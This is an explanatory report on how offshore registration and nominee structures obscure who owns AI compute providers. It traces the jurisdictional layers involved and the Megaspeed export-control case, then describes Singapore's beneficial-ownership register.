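# Offshore registration and hidden ownership of AI compute providers

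## Which countries can claim authority over a compute provider?

An AI compute provider owns or operates AI chips and supplies their computing power, or compute, to other companies or to its own group. The chips sit in data centres, sometimes tens of thousands in one building, and customers use them over the internet to train or run AI models. Three American providers, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, dominate the business, followed by Alibaba and Tencent of China. Many smaller companies also buy chips and rent them out.

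The people who rent or own a chip don't have to be near it, so a provider can have its registration in one country, its managers in another, its machines in a third and its shareholders in a fourth. There are innocent reasons for this, such as cheap electricity in one country and familiar company law in another. It also allows jurisdictional arbitrage, which means choosing where to register or operate because the rules or enforcement there are weaker.

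Export controls make the question pressing. Since October 2022 the United States has required licences for exports of its most advanced AI chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs the controls, needs to know who owns or controls a buyer in a third country, and the buyer's address may reveal little about that.

### The layers of a provider

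Eight facts about a provider can each point to a different country.

| Layer | Question | Where the answer usually lies |
|---|---|---|
| Place of incorporation | Under which country's law does the company exist? | Company register |
| Headquarters | Where do its managers take decisions? | Office leases, payroll, tax filings |
| Ultimate parent | Which company stands at the top of the chain of ownership? | Group accounts, share registers along the chain |
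| Beneficial owner | Which human being ultimately owns or controls it? | Ownership filings, bank files |
| Data centre site | Where are the machines? | Customs, building and power records |
| Owner of the chips | Who holds title to the hardware? | Invoices, leases, loan agreements |
| Operator of the servers | Who can grant or cut off access? | Service contracts, system logs |
| Customer | Who uses the computing power? | Customer accounts and identity checks |

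Academic work on "compute sovereignty", roughly a country's control over the computing power it depends on, uses fewer categories than the table. In *人工智能计算主权* ("AI compute sovereignty"), Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu consider three levels: how much AI compute is on a country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of the chip vendors. They looked at nine public clouds that together have about 70% of the world market, and found that who has compute sovereignty depends on the level chosen. Three levels are enough for a company like Microsoft, whose incorporation, headquarters and top company are all American. For a small private company registered offshore, the provider's nationality has to be split into the first four rows of the table.

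Money laundering investigators have dealt with such companies for longer. In March 2022 the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards in that field, agreed that countries must ensure their authorities can get accurate and current information on companies' true owners. FATF's *Guidance on Beneficial Ownership of Legal Persons* (2023) helps countries do this. The guidance describes criminal networks that deliberately put company formation, assets, professional intermediaries and bank accounts in different countries. One example is a company registered in one country, with a formation agent in a second, a nominee director from a third and a corporate shareholder from a fourth. No single authority can then see the whole arrangement. This structure alone doesn't prove wrongdoing by a compute provider, since a law-abiding multinational may be structured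 the same way.

### Legal owners, beneficial owners and nominees

The legal owner of a company is the person or company named as holder of the shares. The beneficial owner is whoever ultimately owns or controls the company, whatever name is on the shares. Under the definition in the *Guidance on Beneficial Ownership*, only a human being can be a beneficial owner, and a company can have several. An ultimate parent is always a company, so an investigator who identifies it still has to find the people who own or control it.

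A nominee holds shares or a directorship on behalf of someone else, called the nominator. FATF added definitions of both terms when it revised its rules. Suppose Ms A holds every share in a company under a private contract with Mr B, who receives the dividends and tells her how to vote. Ms A is the nominee and legal owner, while Mr B is the nominator and beneficial owner. A list of shareholders will not mention him. Nominee arrangements are lawful in many countries.

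Countries may set a shareholding above which a person counts as a beneficial owner, and the international standard caps that threshold at 25%. A person who controls the company by other means also counts, however small their shareholding. If a bank or other reporting firm cannot identify any beneficial owner, it records the company's senior managing official instead. The *Guidance on Beneficial Ownership* states that this does not change the definition of a beneficial owner, so a complete file can still fail to name one.

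### What different providers own and can see

In colocation, a data centre operator rents space, power and cooling to a tenant who owns the servers. The operator knows who signed the lease, how much electricity the tenant uses and who enters the site. It can lock the tenant out or switch off the power. It normally has no login to the machines, so it cannot tell who the tenant's own customers are.

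A cloud company owns the servers, and often the building, and runs the software that assigns machines to customers. It holds account details, payment records and a log of which chips a customer used and for how long. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist et al., 2024) concludes that such records are probably enough to tell whether a customer is training a large model or running one at scale, and to estimate how much compute the job used. Checking finer details, such as what data went into the training, requires direct access to the customer's code and data.

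Specialised AI clouds rent out almost nothing but AI chips, often in large blocks to a handful of customers. Many keep their own servers in space rented from a colocation company. Some hand whole machines to one customer for months and leave the software to that customer, so they see less of how the machines are used than a general cloud company would. A single chip may therefore have a landlord, a provider, a reseller and a user from four different countries.

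The difference between colocation and cloud services matters when someone says that a country's companies "operate" a data centre. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) counts a company as an operator if it runs a data centre's operations or provides cloud services, and its starting list of operators includes Equinix, mainly a colocation business, along with Amazon and Microsoft. A government that can give orders to Equinix can make it cut power to a tenant's servers, but can't get a list of the tenant's customers from it, because Equinix doesn't have one.

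### Why governments look to providers at all

In 2023 Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, among others, proposed that providers check the identity of customers who use very large amounts of compute. The next year, Heim and colleagues expanded the idea into a general role for providers in AI regulation. Developing the most capable models takes thousands of chips in one place, and few companies own that many. Because chips are physical objects, officials can detect and count them, and owners can withhold them. A regulator that cannot monitor every AI developer might be able to monitor the providers. Banks already do similar work against money laundering, and airlines check passengers' identities and refuse boarding.

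"Governing Through the Cloud" describes four jobs for a compute provider. As a securer, it protects models and data from theft. As a record keeper, it stores information on who used how much compute, so that investigators can trace a model to a legal entity after an incident. As a verifier, it checks the customer's identity and whether the work on the machines matches what the customer declared. As an enforcer, it cuts off customers who break the rules. Providers already cut off accounts, which is easy, but blocking one particular model is much harder because the provider would have to look inside the customer's work.

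President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The order required companies to report the existence and location of computing clusters above 10²⁰ operations per second, and required American cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Commerce Department's proposed rule would also have required providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and their beneficial owners. This requirement would have applied only to US providers and their foreign resellers, so it would not have covered a company registered offshore that owned its chips and did not resell a US provider's service.

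Heim and colleagues write that the scheme depends on many countries adopting it, because AI work could otherwise move to places with less oversight. They also warn that a provider and a developer have an unusually strong incentive to collude on false reports if they belong to the same firm or are close partners. So a regulator needs to know who owns a provider to decide how far to trust its records, and it also needs the legal power to demand them.

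### Grounds of jurisdiction

International law treats making a rule and enforcing it as separate powers. The leading case is still the *Lotus* judgment of 1927, about a collision on the high seas between a French and a Turkish ship. The Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state "may not exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State" unless some rule permits it. The court gave states much more freedom to make laws about events abroad. Kamminga (2020), in *Extraterritoriality*, considers the judgment's wording too generous on that point and reads state practice as requiring a sufficient connection between the state and the conduct. Ryngaert, in *International jurisdiction law*, writes that a state can enforce its laws only on its own territory, so its rules for conduct abroad may go unenforced without help from other states.

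**Territory.** The state where the data centre stands has the strongest claim. If its law allows, its officials can enter the building, count and seize chips, question staff, order the landlord to cut the power and fine anyone with assets in the country. Not many states host AI data centres. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports a count of 225 cloud regions (clusters of large data centres), of which 132, in 33 countries, had AI accelerators. This count can miss chips that a small provider keeps in a rented hall, so the true number of host countries may be higher.

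**Nationality.** A state may also regulate its nationals abroad, and Kamminga includes companies among them. The usual test of a company's nationality is its place of incorporation, which the International Court of Justice relied on in the 1970 *Barcelona Traction* case, a dispute about diplomatic protection. Under this test, the country where an offshore company is incorporated has the nationality claim over it. Another state can instead order a parent company in its territory to produce what a foreign subsidiary holds.

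A state can use a company's nationality mainly to demand its records wherever they are held, fine it, prosecute managers within reach, or strike it off the register. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 is one example, which Congress passed after American investigators had trouble getting data that US providers stored abroad. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges Chinese citizens and companies to assist the state's intelligence work. Richardson and colleagues call operators "jurisdictional hooks" because of such powers, and estimate that US companies operate 48%, by investment value, of the non-US data centre projects in their dataset. They add that a claim of jurisdiction is not the same as control, which depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing agreements between states. A provider's home state may also order something that the host state forbids.

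A vendor's home government can make demands of it even when the processing happens in another country. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models in use, finds that large vendors already sell services that keep processing inside a named region. Customers sometimes hope that choosing a location will settle which country has authority, but it doesn't change the vendor's nationality.

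**Control over exported goods.** US export rules still apply to a controlled chip after it is sold, so moving it from one foreign country to another can require a US licence. This ground has the least settled basis in international law of those above. In 1982 the United States tried to stop non-US firms from exporting oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. Kamminga records that strong diplomatic protests and countermeasures followed, and that the United States eventually suspended enforcement. The usual defence of such controls is that a state may act against threats from abroad to its essential interests, but Kamminga calls the conditions for doing so ill-defined.

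In practice, the control works mainly through the supplier. A chip company with American staff, assets and technology has to obey BIS, regardless of how an international court might view the rule's reach. BIS can refuse a licence, penalise the seller, or put the buyer on the Entity List, its list of parties to whom nobody may supply controlled items without a licence. Some chip rules also apply a headquarters test, which considers where a company or its ultimate parent is headquartered, wherever the goods go. These powers do not let American officials enter a foreign data centre without the host country's consent, and a ban on new chips does not stop existing ones from running.

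### A worked example

Tern Compute Ltd, an invented company, is incorporated in the British Virgin Islands (BVI), a British overseas territory with its own company law. A nominee there holds all the shares. The only director and a dozen engineers work in Singapore. Tern owns 4,000 American-designed chips in a colocation hall in Malaysia and rents them all to an AI developer in Turkey. Investigators want to know who owns Tern and whether the chips are still where Tern said they would be. The table assumes that each country has a statute that authorises the step.

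| Government | Its link to Tern | What it can compel alone | What it has to learn from others |
|---|---|---|---|
| BVI | Incorporation | Ownership and nominee details from the company and its local agent; fines; striking off | Whether Tern has any chips, where they are, who rents them |
| Singapore | Director, engineers, probably the bank account | Testimony, contracts and customer records; a freeze on local accounts | Who stands behind the nominee; what is physically in the hall |
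| Malaysia | Data centre site | Entry, a count of the chips, seizure, an order to cut the power | Who owns Tern; who the customer is; what the export licence allowed |
| Turkey | Customer | The developer's contracts, payments and account of its work | Whose chips they are and where they stand |
| United States | Origin of the chips | Sales records from the supplier; an end to further shipments | Whether the chips have moved; who owns Tern and from where |

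Malaysian inspectors could establish in a day that the hall contains 4,000 chips with the right serial numbers. The landlord's lease would show that the tenant is a BVI company, but the inspectors might learn nothing more in Malaysia and would have to ask the BVI for the owner's name. Chambers' *Transparency, Licensing or Prohibition*, a survey of nominee rules from a legal publisher, reports that since January 2025 BVI companies have had to tell the Registrar when a shareholder is a nominee, and for whom. The Registrar therefore has the name if Tern filed truthfully. If the filing is false, the BVI has no data centre to search or engineers to question, and any government that relies on the filing will be misinformed too.

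Singapore is in a stronger position than it may appear from the table, because Tern's director and engineers are there. The director presumably knows who gives the instructions, and the engineers can list the customers and close an account from their desks. If Tern moves these people to Dubai, Singapore loses those powers and is left with perhaps a bank account and some old records, while the chips keep running in Malaysia for the same customer.

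## Who owned Megaspeed, and what did the records show?

Megaspeed International is a real company with a layout much like Tern's. It is registered in Singapore, where it has a small office, and its chips are mainly in Malaysia and Indonesia. It launched in 2023 and within three years was the largest South-East Asian buyer of chips from Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for advanced AI chips. The US government is investigating whether Megaspeed broke the export controls on those chips. Megaspeed denies doing so, and prosecutors have announced no charges against the company.

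The case raises three separate questions: who owned Megaspeed, who used its chips, and whether any of the chips went to China. Finding a hidden Chinese owner would not prove smuggling, because the company could have kept every chip in Malaysia, and finding a Singaporean owner would not rule it out.

### From 7Road to Huang Le Limited

Megaspeed began as 7Road International, the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese gaming group called 7Road Holdings. The group's top company is registered in the Cayman Islands, but its shares trade in Hong Kong, so outsiders can learn a good deal about its owners. According to the financial data site etnet, at the end of 2024 the chairman, Meng Shuqi, held 19.2%, another individual held 14.9%, a Shanghai investment firm held 12.8%, and the Chinese company Zhejiang Century Huatong held about 10%.

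While 7Road owned the Singapore company, anyone checking could have quickly found a Chinese parent, but tracing 7Road's own owners was harder. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025), which drew on commercial databases of company and trade records, lists the Chinese central government and several local governments among them. None of these governments is among the largest named shareholders, so they may hold their stakes through an investment firm or have smaller ones. In a letter to the Commerce Secretary, Senator Tom Cotton (2025) called 7Road "government-owned", which the shareholder list alone doesn't support.

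7Road sold the subsidiary in March 2023, five months after the United States introduced its chip controls. According to The Straits Times' *Alice Huang's other business* (2026), corporate records identify the new shareholder as Huang Le Limited, a British Virgin Islands company. Alice Huang, also known as Huang Le, joined the subsidiary's board on 6 March, and the subsidiary changed its name to Megaspeed International the next day. She already had ties to 7Road, which had agreed in 2019 to pay one billion yuan for a gaming business owned by her and a company of hers. She had also been executive director of a Shanghai fund that invested in 7Road.

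After the sale, the Singapore register listed a BVI company, Huang Le Limited, as shareholder and Huang as a director. It did not show who owned Huang Le Limited. The company's name strongly suggested that Huang did, and Bloomberg later described Huang as its controller, but a person can put their name on a company and hold it for someone else. A shareholder register also does not show who paid for the shares or whether the seller kept a private claim on the business.

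### Swiftdata and its only shareholder

Huang left the board in November 2023, after eight months. Tan Yong Pong, a Singaporean, and Kang Kai, an Australian, joined it. The shares passed to Swiftdata, a Singapore company formed that year and wholly owned by Tan. The Straits Times' *Swiftdata, owner of Nvidia-linked Megaspeed, lists address occupied by interior design firm* cites current records from the Accounting and Corporate Regulatory Authority (ACRA), Singapore's company registrar, which list Swiftdata as the holder of all 10 million Megaspeed shares and Tan as the sole director of both companies.

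On paper, this was Megaspeed's clearest ownership chain so far, because both companies in it were Singaporean and it ended with a named person. The public entries could not show whether Tan held Swiftdata for himself or as a nominee, like Ms A in the earlier example. Singapore companies also have to file details of their controllers, but the public can't read those filings. No public evidence proves that Tan is a nominee.

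Reporters had trouble finding him. In October 2025 The New York Times followed Swiftdata's registered address to an accounting firm, whose employees did not know how to reach him. That month Cheong and Lim (2025), in *The Megaspeed Mystery*, traced another of his companies to a co-working space where the receptionist had no record of it. In April 2026 Swiftdata moved its registered address to a unit in a business complex called Midview City. A Straits Times reporter who went there on 11 November found an interior design firm. Its co-founder said that the firm had been there for more than four years, that he did not know Swiftdata or Megaspeed, and that somebody must have used the address without the firm's knowledge. However, according to ACRA's records, Swiftdata and the design firm have the same company secretary.

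Many small companies register at the office of an accountant or secretary, so an odd address is weak evidence of anything, but a letter sent there might not reach Megaspeed's owner. A family member told The Straits Times in October 2025 that Tan no longer lived at his registered home and was believed to be in China. The New York Times placed him in Shanghai using business records and his social media account. A statement on Megaspeed's website on 12 November 2026 still carried his name as chairman and chief executive.

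C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates smuggling through public records, examined the same chain and concluded that Megaspeed has a "web of ultimate beneficial owners" who may have ties to China (C4ADS, 2026). C4ADS calls the ownership "unresolved" in a fuller account published by Tom's Hardware, *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. This is consistent with ACRA's entries, which identify the legal owner but not the beneficial owner.

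### Who ran Megaspeed after November 2023?

Alice Huang owned Megaspeed, according to Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs. In a statement of 12 November 2026, the ministry described her as Megaspeed's former chief executive, chairperson and one of its "key controllers", and she held those roles after leaving the board. The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences* (2026) reports that the police assessed that she had given inaccurate information to play down her role, issued her a stern warning and barred her from re-entering the country. They did not find enough evidence that she had committed offences over declarations about servers. Megaspeed says she left on 30 August 2025.

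Huang was on Megaspeed's register of directors during the eight months when the company had almost no revenue. She was no longer on it when Megaspeed was buying thousands of chips. Large shipments began in June 2024, and a supplier who checked the register that summer would not have found her name. However, C4ADS found that a conference in 2025 billed her as the company's chairwoman.

The ministry's phrase "key controllers" does not specify whether Huang's control of Megaspeed came from shares, a private contract or only her job. Someone who controls a company without holding shares can be a beneficial owner, but running it as a hired chief executive is not enough. The ministry's statement is therefore good evidence that Huang had power over Megaspeed and weaker evidence that she owned it.

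She also owned VFO International Group, a Hong Kong company that supplied Megaspeed subsidiaries with Nvidia-branded networking equipment and other components. The Straits Times reviewed 105 trade entries for VFO on Sayari, a commercial database. Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary was the buyer in 90 of them, and Speedmatrix, its main Malaysian subsidiary, was the buyer in ten. Another 13 entries show VFO buying from the Indonesian company. An accounting professor told the newspaper that deals between related companies are not inherently illegal, but that people with interests on both sides should disclose them and use market prices. Private companies rarely publish such details.

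In April 2025 Huang transferred her VFO shares to Linden Vale Limited, another BVI company. She resigned as a VFO director on 23 June, the day before Singapore police interviewed her. Linden Vale and Huang Le Limited have the same BVI address, but this is weak evidence of a link because one registered agent there can provide an address for many unrelated clients. The Straits Times notes that it is not known whether Huang is the beneficial owner of Linden Vale.

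### What Nvidia checked

Nvidia told The New York Times in October 2025 that its compliance team had looked into Megaspeed and concluded that a company headquartered outside China wholly owned and operated it, with "no China shareholders". Nvidia's chip sales to Megaspeed would have been illegal if Megaspeed had still been a Chinese subsidiary.

The finding about shareholders matches the Singapore register. Swiftdata and Tan are both Singaporean. The finding is probably correct about the legal owners, but it doesn't show who might control the company through them.

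It is less certain where the company was run from. A human resources manager at the Singapore office told The New York Times that most of the directors lived in China and seldom visited, and that Tan was never there. Only two employees were in the office that day. If the manager was right, many of the company's decisions may have been made in China, even though its registration, office lease and shareholder were all in Singapore.

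Bloomberg published its own investigation in December 2025. Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025), which summarises it, reports that Nvidia formally appointed Megaspeed an Nvidia Cloud Partner four days after Swiftdata became Megaspeed's owner. Somebody may have arranged the transfer to get Megaspeed through Nvidia's checks, but it is also normal for a company to settle its ownership before it signs an important contract. The dates fit both explanations.

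Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list in June 2025. This became public only on 16 November 2026, in a joint statement by the US Commerce and Justice Departments. In October 2025, Nvidia's spokesman still described Megaspeed as a "small commercial cloud" that followed US rules, and said Nvidia's inspectors had found no evidence of diversion, meaning the movement of controlled chips to an unauthorised user or use. The spokesman confirmed that new orders had stopped months earlier but gave no reason. The two positions don't strictly conflict, because a supplier can stop selling as a precaution without having found a breach. But Nvidia's public account left out the "no sell" listing, which was important to anyone relying on that account.

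### How much did Megaspeed buy, and with what money?

Megaspeed's total assets grew almost 90-fold in a year, from $32.9 million in 2023 to almost $3 billion in 2024, according to the accounts it filed in Singapore. Revenue rose from almost nothing to $294.3 million. Liabilities rose from $22.9 million to almost $3 billion, so nearly all of the growth was funded by money the company owed, and very little by its shareholder. At the end of 2023 it had $5.7 million in cash, according to Bloomberg. Its auditors gave unqualified opinions, the best available result, which means they judged the accounts to be fair. Auditors can reach that opinion without finding out who controls the shareholder. Megaspeed has not made its 2025 accounts public.

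Estimates of Megaspeed's purchases differ because they cover different things. The latest comes from internal documents that Reuters reviewed in December 2026. Mint's *Nvidia Blackwell’s $3.6 billion deals* reports the main figures.

| Amount | What it counts | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly $2 billion | More than 200 shipments to Speedmatrix, June 2024 to June 2025 | Trade records from ImportGenius, used by The New York Times |
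| At least $4.6 billion, about 136,000 chips | Imports into Malaysia and Indonesia, 2023 to November 2025 | Customs data, used by Bloomberg and summarised by Thairath Online |
| $13.3 billion | 110 contract approvals in 2024 and 2025 | Internal company records, reviewed by Reuters and reported by Mint |

The customs figure is the best guide to what arrived. More than half of the chips it covers were from Nvidia's Blackwell series, which the United States bars from export to China. The $13.3 billion is a total of approved contracts, and the documents behind it include equipment orders, customer deposits, data centre agreements and loans, so it doesn't measure how much hardware was delivered. Tom's Hardware wrote as though $4.6 billion of hardware had moved to China, but the C4ADS summary says only that Megaspeed imported it.

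Most of the chips in the first row came from Aivres, the California subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the US Entity List. The New York Times found that shipments of advanced chips had stopped by late July 2025. Sayari lists a later delivery of an Nvidia board for high-performance chips, which reached Speedmatrix on 18 November 2025, five months after Nvidia's "no sell" decision. The board may have come from a dealer's stock or been a spare part.

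### The money from Apex

The Business Times' *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (2026) describes an agreement of 18 June 2024 between Speedmatrix and Apex Enterprise Solutions (Singapore), a lender or customer. Speedmatrix pledged specified computer and network equipment, intellectual property and related rights as security, giving Apex a claim on those assets if Speedmatrix failed to meet certain obligations. Malaysian records still showed the security as active on 11 November 2026.

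Apex belongs to Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company. Its immediate parent is Cloud Intelligence (Cayman) Holding, and its ultimate parent is Alibaba Group Holding, also a Cayman company. The Cayman registrations did not hide Alibaba's ownership, because ACRA's records list the ultimate parent and Alibaba is a well-known public company. Apex's link to Megaspeed was harder to spot. Somebody who looked up Megaspeed in Singapore would have found Swiftdata and Tan, but the pledge to Apex was in another country's records, under the name of a subsidiary.

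Nine days after the agreement, Speedmatrix imported $25.4 million of servers with Nvidia chips from Aivres. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that Apex's money or backing helped start the buying. In May 2026 Culper Research, an American short-seller that stood to gain if Nvidia's shares fell, alleged that Alibaba may have sent billions of dollars through Apex to pay for Megaspeed's chips.

The Reuters documents make large payments from Apex much more credible. One entry records a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems, and another records a $1.52 billion order for 440 systems with Blackwell chips. Both come to about $3.5 million per system. If the systems were similar and the second entry reflects their full price, the deposit would have covered the cost of the machines. Both entries changed an existing contract under which Apex would rent computing power and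 Megaspeed would own the hardware. Reuters had earlier reported about $4.2 billion in advance payments from Apex to Megaspeed and other companies. Business Today's *Megaspeed recorded $13.3 billion in Nvidia chip deals with Alibaba unit, others* repeats that figure.

A customer that pays in advance and takes security over the equipment can have a great deal of influence over a company without owning it, as lenders often do. A list of shareholders would show none of this, so Nvidia's statement about "no China shareholders" would remain accurate even if Alibaba had paid for most of the chips.

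### Who used the chips?

Alibaba is the only large customer named in the reporting. Bloomberg called it a key client, and the Financial Times reported in November 2026 that it was among the biggest customers of Megaspeed's South-East Asian cloud business. The human resources manager in Singapore had said a year earlier that most clients were Chinese. Neither Alibaba nor Megaspeed answered The Straits Times' questions about their commercial relationship.

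The New York Times also reported that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. The data centre belongs to the Malaysian company YTL Power. According to The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (2026), YTL called suggestions that its data centres had helped to transfer Nvidia chips to Chinese customers "completely untrue", and said it supplied space, power, cooling and connectivity. Alibaba could still have used the chips even if YTL's account of its own role is true, since a colocation landlord doesn't normally know its tenant's customers.

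The internal contracts show what Apex ordered, but not who used the computing power or whether anyone logged in from China. Apex described its business as procurement, so the users may have been other parts of Alibaba or customers of Alibaba's cloud.

When Bloomberg published its investigation, US rules allowed Chinese companies to rent advanced chips outside China. The US government only moved to restrict this in November 2026. Earlier arrangements could still be unlawful, for example if a provider bought and ran chips on behalf of a Chinese company rather than as an independent business. The Apex contracts may matter to investigators for that reason.

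### Did any chips go to China?

US suspicion of Megaspeed goes back at least to September 2024, when a BIS official visited its Malaysian data centre. Three people familiar with the inspection told The New York Times that Nvidia equipment was still in its boxes. This worried officials because smugglers sometimes show inspectors boxed goods and then ship them elsewhere. But unopened boxes are also fairly ordinary at a site whose owner has just bought a billion dollars of equipment in about three months. The same people said US officials suspected that some chips had gone to China but had no conclusive evidence.

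Bloomberg compared the number of chips imported with the data centre capacity it could identify, and could not account for all the chips. The rest could have left Malaysia and Indonesia, or been in storage or in rented halls that Bloomberg had not connected with Megaspeed. Bloomberg reported no clear evidence of illegal transfers to China. Nvidia said it had inspected the sites several times and that all the chips were there.

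The December 2026 contract records show no shipment to China either. Business Today later ran a headline about a report of restricted Nvidia chips at a Shanghai data centre linked to Megaspeed. Serial numbers in Shanghai that matched Megaspeed's import papers would be far stronger evidence than boxes or capacity estimates. Singapore's police and Malaysia's customs service are each looking into whether servers left Malaysia.

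Megaspeed announced on 12 November that it had hired a US law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its chips and review its compliance. If the lawyers publish the chips' serial numbers and locations, others can check them. A total alone would be less convincing because Megaspeed is paying the lawyers.

### The US inquiry and the Entity List

The Commerce Department opened its inquiry in 2024 after its own monitoring found suspicious activity. The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) describes the later steps, based on the joint statement of 16 November. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June BIS agents and Singaporean officers carried out an on-site check and interviewed the chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. In October 2025 Senator Cotton wrote to the Commerce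 Department asking it to investigate Megaspeed's "suspicious ownership", apparently without knowing how far the inquiry had gone.

The case became front-page news in the autumn of 2026 because of a relationship between Alice Huang and Nvidia's chief executive, and because of suspicions that she was involved in espionage, which China calls groundless. Pressure inside the government to put Megaspeed on the Entity List had been building before then. CBS News' *Trump administration adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist after Jensen Huang scandal* quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that other agencies had wanted the company listed "for months".

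BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies to the US trade blacklist on 23 November 2026. It cited a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in the diversion" of advanced computing products, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist*. BIS can judge that such a risk exists without proving that any diversion took place. The notice did not identify particular chips or recipients. BIS will normally refuse licence applications to supply the seven companies.

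| Listed company | Place of registration | Link to Megaspeed |
|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed International | Singapore | The company itself |
| Swiftdata | Singapore | Sole shareholder |
| Apex Enterprise Solutions | Singapore | Alibaba subsidiary with security over Speedmatrix's assets |
| Speedmatrix | Malaysia | Wholly owned subsidiary |
| MSFusion | Malaysia | Wholly owned in 2024; a Cayman company now holds the shares |
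| PT Megaspeed International | Indonesia, though the US notice placed it in Malaysia | Subsidiary |
| Megaspeed (Thailand) | Thailand | Subsidiary, 99.99% owned |

It is hard to keep a list of these companies accurate. MSFusion was dormant at the end of 2024, but by August 2025 it had agreed to pay about $65 million for a proposed data centre site in Johor. By 2026 its sole shareholder was WFCT Cayman Holdings, according to Malaysian filings. The filings don't show who owns the Cayman company, so the change could be a genuine sale or a transfer within the same circle of owners.

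The other entry is PT Megaspeed International. "PT" is the Indonesian label for a limited company. The day after the listing, Malaysia's trade ministry said no company by that name existed in Malaysia. Megaspeed's 2024 accounts include a Malaysian subsidiary called Megaspeed International and an Indonesian one called PT Megaspeed International Indonesia, so the US government may have confused the two in its notice. The accounts also show subsidiaries in Australia and the United States, which are not on the list.

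Experts disagree about how much the listing adds. Chris McGuire, a former White House export control official, pointed out that BIS had left off the Footnote 4 designation, which extends a listing to more foreign-made goods. Nvidia's chips are mostly made in Taiwan, so McGuire argued that the listing would hardly affect Megaspeed's ability to buy them. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* disagrees, because a separate rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made. On this reading, Megaspeed already needed a licence, and the listing makes a refusal likely. The second argument is more convincing for the most advanced chips, but Footnote 4 would still have made a difference for less powerful foreign-made ones.

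Megaspeed responded to the accusations a week before the listing, saying that it conducted "legitimate and lawful business" and that reports about its supply chain lacked verifiable evidence, according to Financial Express' *Megaspeed breaks silence on Alice Huang, rejects reports about business* (2026). After the listing, Alibaba called the addition of Apex a mistake, promised to challenge it through every legal avenue, and said Apex had never diverted chips covered by US restrictions, according to Eastern Eye's *US blacklists Megaspeed at centre of Nvidia scandal*.

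## What do company registers record, and who can see it?

Reporters consulted the Megaspeed and Swiftdata entries in Singapore's public company register. ACRA, the registrar, also keeps a non-public database of the people who ultimately control Singapore companies. Many countries now keep both kinds of record.

A register of companies gives a company's name, number, registered office and usually its directors, and in some countries its shareholders. Creditors and courts use it to confirm that the company exists and find out where to send papers. Any shareholders it lists are the legal owners, not necessarily the beneficial ones. For a beneficial-ownership register, the company must trace each shareholding to a human being, then report that person's name to the state or keep it ready for inspectors.

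### The international standard

Beneficial-ownership registers spread largely because of Recommendation 24, the part of FATF's anti-money-laundering standard that deals with companies. Open Ownership (2025), a non-profit that has advised more than 40 countries on ownership disclosure, calls a central register the "backbone" of the recommendation. A country may use another mechanism if it serves the authorities just as efficiently. It may deal with nominees by making them disclose their status, licensing them or banning them. Recommendation 24 does not require any country to open its register to the public.

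The standard also covers foreign companies that pose a risk and have "sufficient links" to a country. Each country decides what counts, but FATF's notes to the recommendation suggest staff, local investment and significant business activity as possible tests. Tern, the invented BVI company with engineers in Singapore and chips in Malaysia, has links to both countries, and either could demand its owners' names under its own law.

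FATF's members assess one another and publish ratings. FATF cannot fine anyone, but it can put a country on a "grey list" for closer monitoring, which tends to make banks wary of that country. FATF's *Mutual Evaluation of Singapore* (2026) rated the country "partially compliant" with Recommendation 24, the second-lowest of four grades. The assessors, whose visit ended in July 2025, thought Singapore understood fairly well how criminals misuse locally incorporated companies. They were less satisfied with its understanding of complex structures and of foreign companies that operate there without registering, a group that would include Tern if it never registered with ACRA.

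### From the filing to the fine

Singapore's procedure is useful to follow in detail because many companies in the region's chip trade are registered there. ACRA's *Filing with the Central Register of Registrable Controllers (RORC)* sets out the steps. "Registrable controller" is Singapore's term for a beneficial owner.

**Who files.** The company files through a director, its secretary or a licensed service provider. A new company must file on the day it registers. An existing company keeps its own private register and has two business days to report any change in it to ACRA. In June 2025, the deadline for updating the private register rose from two business days to seven calendar days, according to the law firm Allen & Gledhill (2025). A change of owner can therefore legally take more than a week to reach ACRA. Some entities are exempt. FATF's *Singapore's measures to counter money laundering,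 terrorist financing and proliferation financing* notes that the database leaves out variable capital companies, a legal form for investment funds.

Singapore's Companies Act counts a person as an owner if they hold more than 25% of a company's shares or votes, or control it in another way, such as through a right to appoint most of the board. If the company believes it has no such person, or cannot identify one, it gives the details of its chief executive or of a director with executive control.

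ACRA's published procedure suggests that nobody there checks a filing before accepting it. Processing is "immediate", and attaching the owner's confirmation is encouraged but optional. FATF's assessors called the information "largely unverified" beyond the checks that banks and service providers make on their own customers. *Singapore corporate register*, a guide from Kyckr, a company that sells register data, is more favourable, reporting that a specialised ACRA unit has used data analytics since 2023 to find anomalous activity, particularly among service providers. Both accounts can be true, because software can detect that one address serves 300 companies but can't tell whether Tan Yong Pong owns Swiftdata for himself or for someone else.

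Since November 2025, Britain has required new directors and beneficial owners to prove their identity, and existing ones had to do the same over the next year. This makes it harder to file an invented name, but someone who has proved their identity can still claim shares that belong to somebody else.

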